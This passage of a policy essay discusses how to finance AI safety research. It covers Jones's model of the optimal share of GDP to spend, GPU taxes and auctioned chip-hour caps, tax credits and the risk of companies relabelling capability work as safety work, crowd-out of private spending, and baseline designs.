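Jones's main case assumes a one-time 1% risk at the end of a decade. It also assumes that unlimited spending could cut this risk in half, and that spending one full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If unlimited spending could remove only a fifth of the risk, the best level falls to 5.9%. These figures leave out future generations, and including one as large as the present population raises the 15.8% to 29.5%.

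Jones also tried 10 million combinations of assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in about two thirds of cases. In the other third it was almost always zero, because the risk was low, the spending was ineffective, or both. These fractions are not probabilities, because Jones chose the range for each assumption, and nobody has measured how much AI safety spending reduces the risk. One per cent of American GDP is almost $300 billion a year, and his model doesn't account for whether there are enough trained researchers to use it well. His results support a large increase in spending more strongly than they support any particular budget.

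He ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and spend the money on safety research. In the earlier example, the developer uses 100 million chip-hours and pays $100 million in tax, at $1 per chip-hour. That would pay for 50 million untaxed chip-hours of safety research at $2 each. A cap would raise the same amount if the government auctioned the permits, because they would also sell for $1 per chip-hour, but it would raise nothing if the government gave them away.

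A chip tax can help pay for safety research, but the government should set the research budget separately from the tax revenue. The right tax depends on how much harm another chip-hour does, and the right budget depends on what safety research can achieve. If the law tied the budget to the revenue, research would lose money whenever developers used fewer chips, even if they did so because the tax was working.

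### Relabelled research and replaced spending

Companies could claim support for capability work by calling it safety research. Arbel replies that auditors can check claims, and that companies already have such strong reasons to invest in capability that it would make no sense to devise an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. That is a fair answer to the fear that safety money will speed up capability work, but a company could still misuse a tax credit by relabeling research it had already planned. If it relabels $1 billion of that research, a 20% credit gives it $200 million for no extra work.

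The line between safety work and commercial work is unclear even when a company is honest. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the staff Anthropic is moving to safety projects will work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company is also building restricted computing clusters to protect its models and technology from theft. Better security can keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it, but it also protects trade secrets, so the company would pay for some of it anyway. A narrower credit could cover only published work with little commercial value. This would exclude some useful projects but leave companies less commercial work to relabel as safety research.

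Public money can also replace private spending. If a company planned to spend $100 million on safety but cuts that to $60 million after receiving a $50 million grant, total spending rises to $110 million, only $10 million more than planned. Arbel argues that the aim is to change where a rich company puts its next dollar, and he says the rare-disease credit did this. The number of new drugs is consistent with his argument, but it doesn't show how many of those drugs companies would have developed without the credit.

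A government could reduce the waste by paying a credit only on spending above a baseline. If the baseline is the previous year's spending and the credit is 25%, an extra dollar of spending earns the company 25 cents this year but raises next year's baseline, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. A baseline fixed before the programme starts avoids this, provided companies can't lower the baseline by spending less beforehand.

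Grants to universities and independent laboratories replace less company spending than grants to companies do, because companies weren't paying for most of that work. But they may draw researchers away from companies. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the number of scientists is fixed, so everyone who moves to clean research leaves dirty research. If new safety jobs attracted people from capability teams, the grants would also slow capability research a little. If the jobs attracted people from companies' safety teams, much of the grant money would only move safety research from one employer to another.
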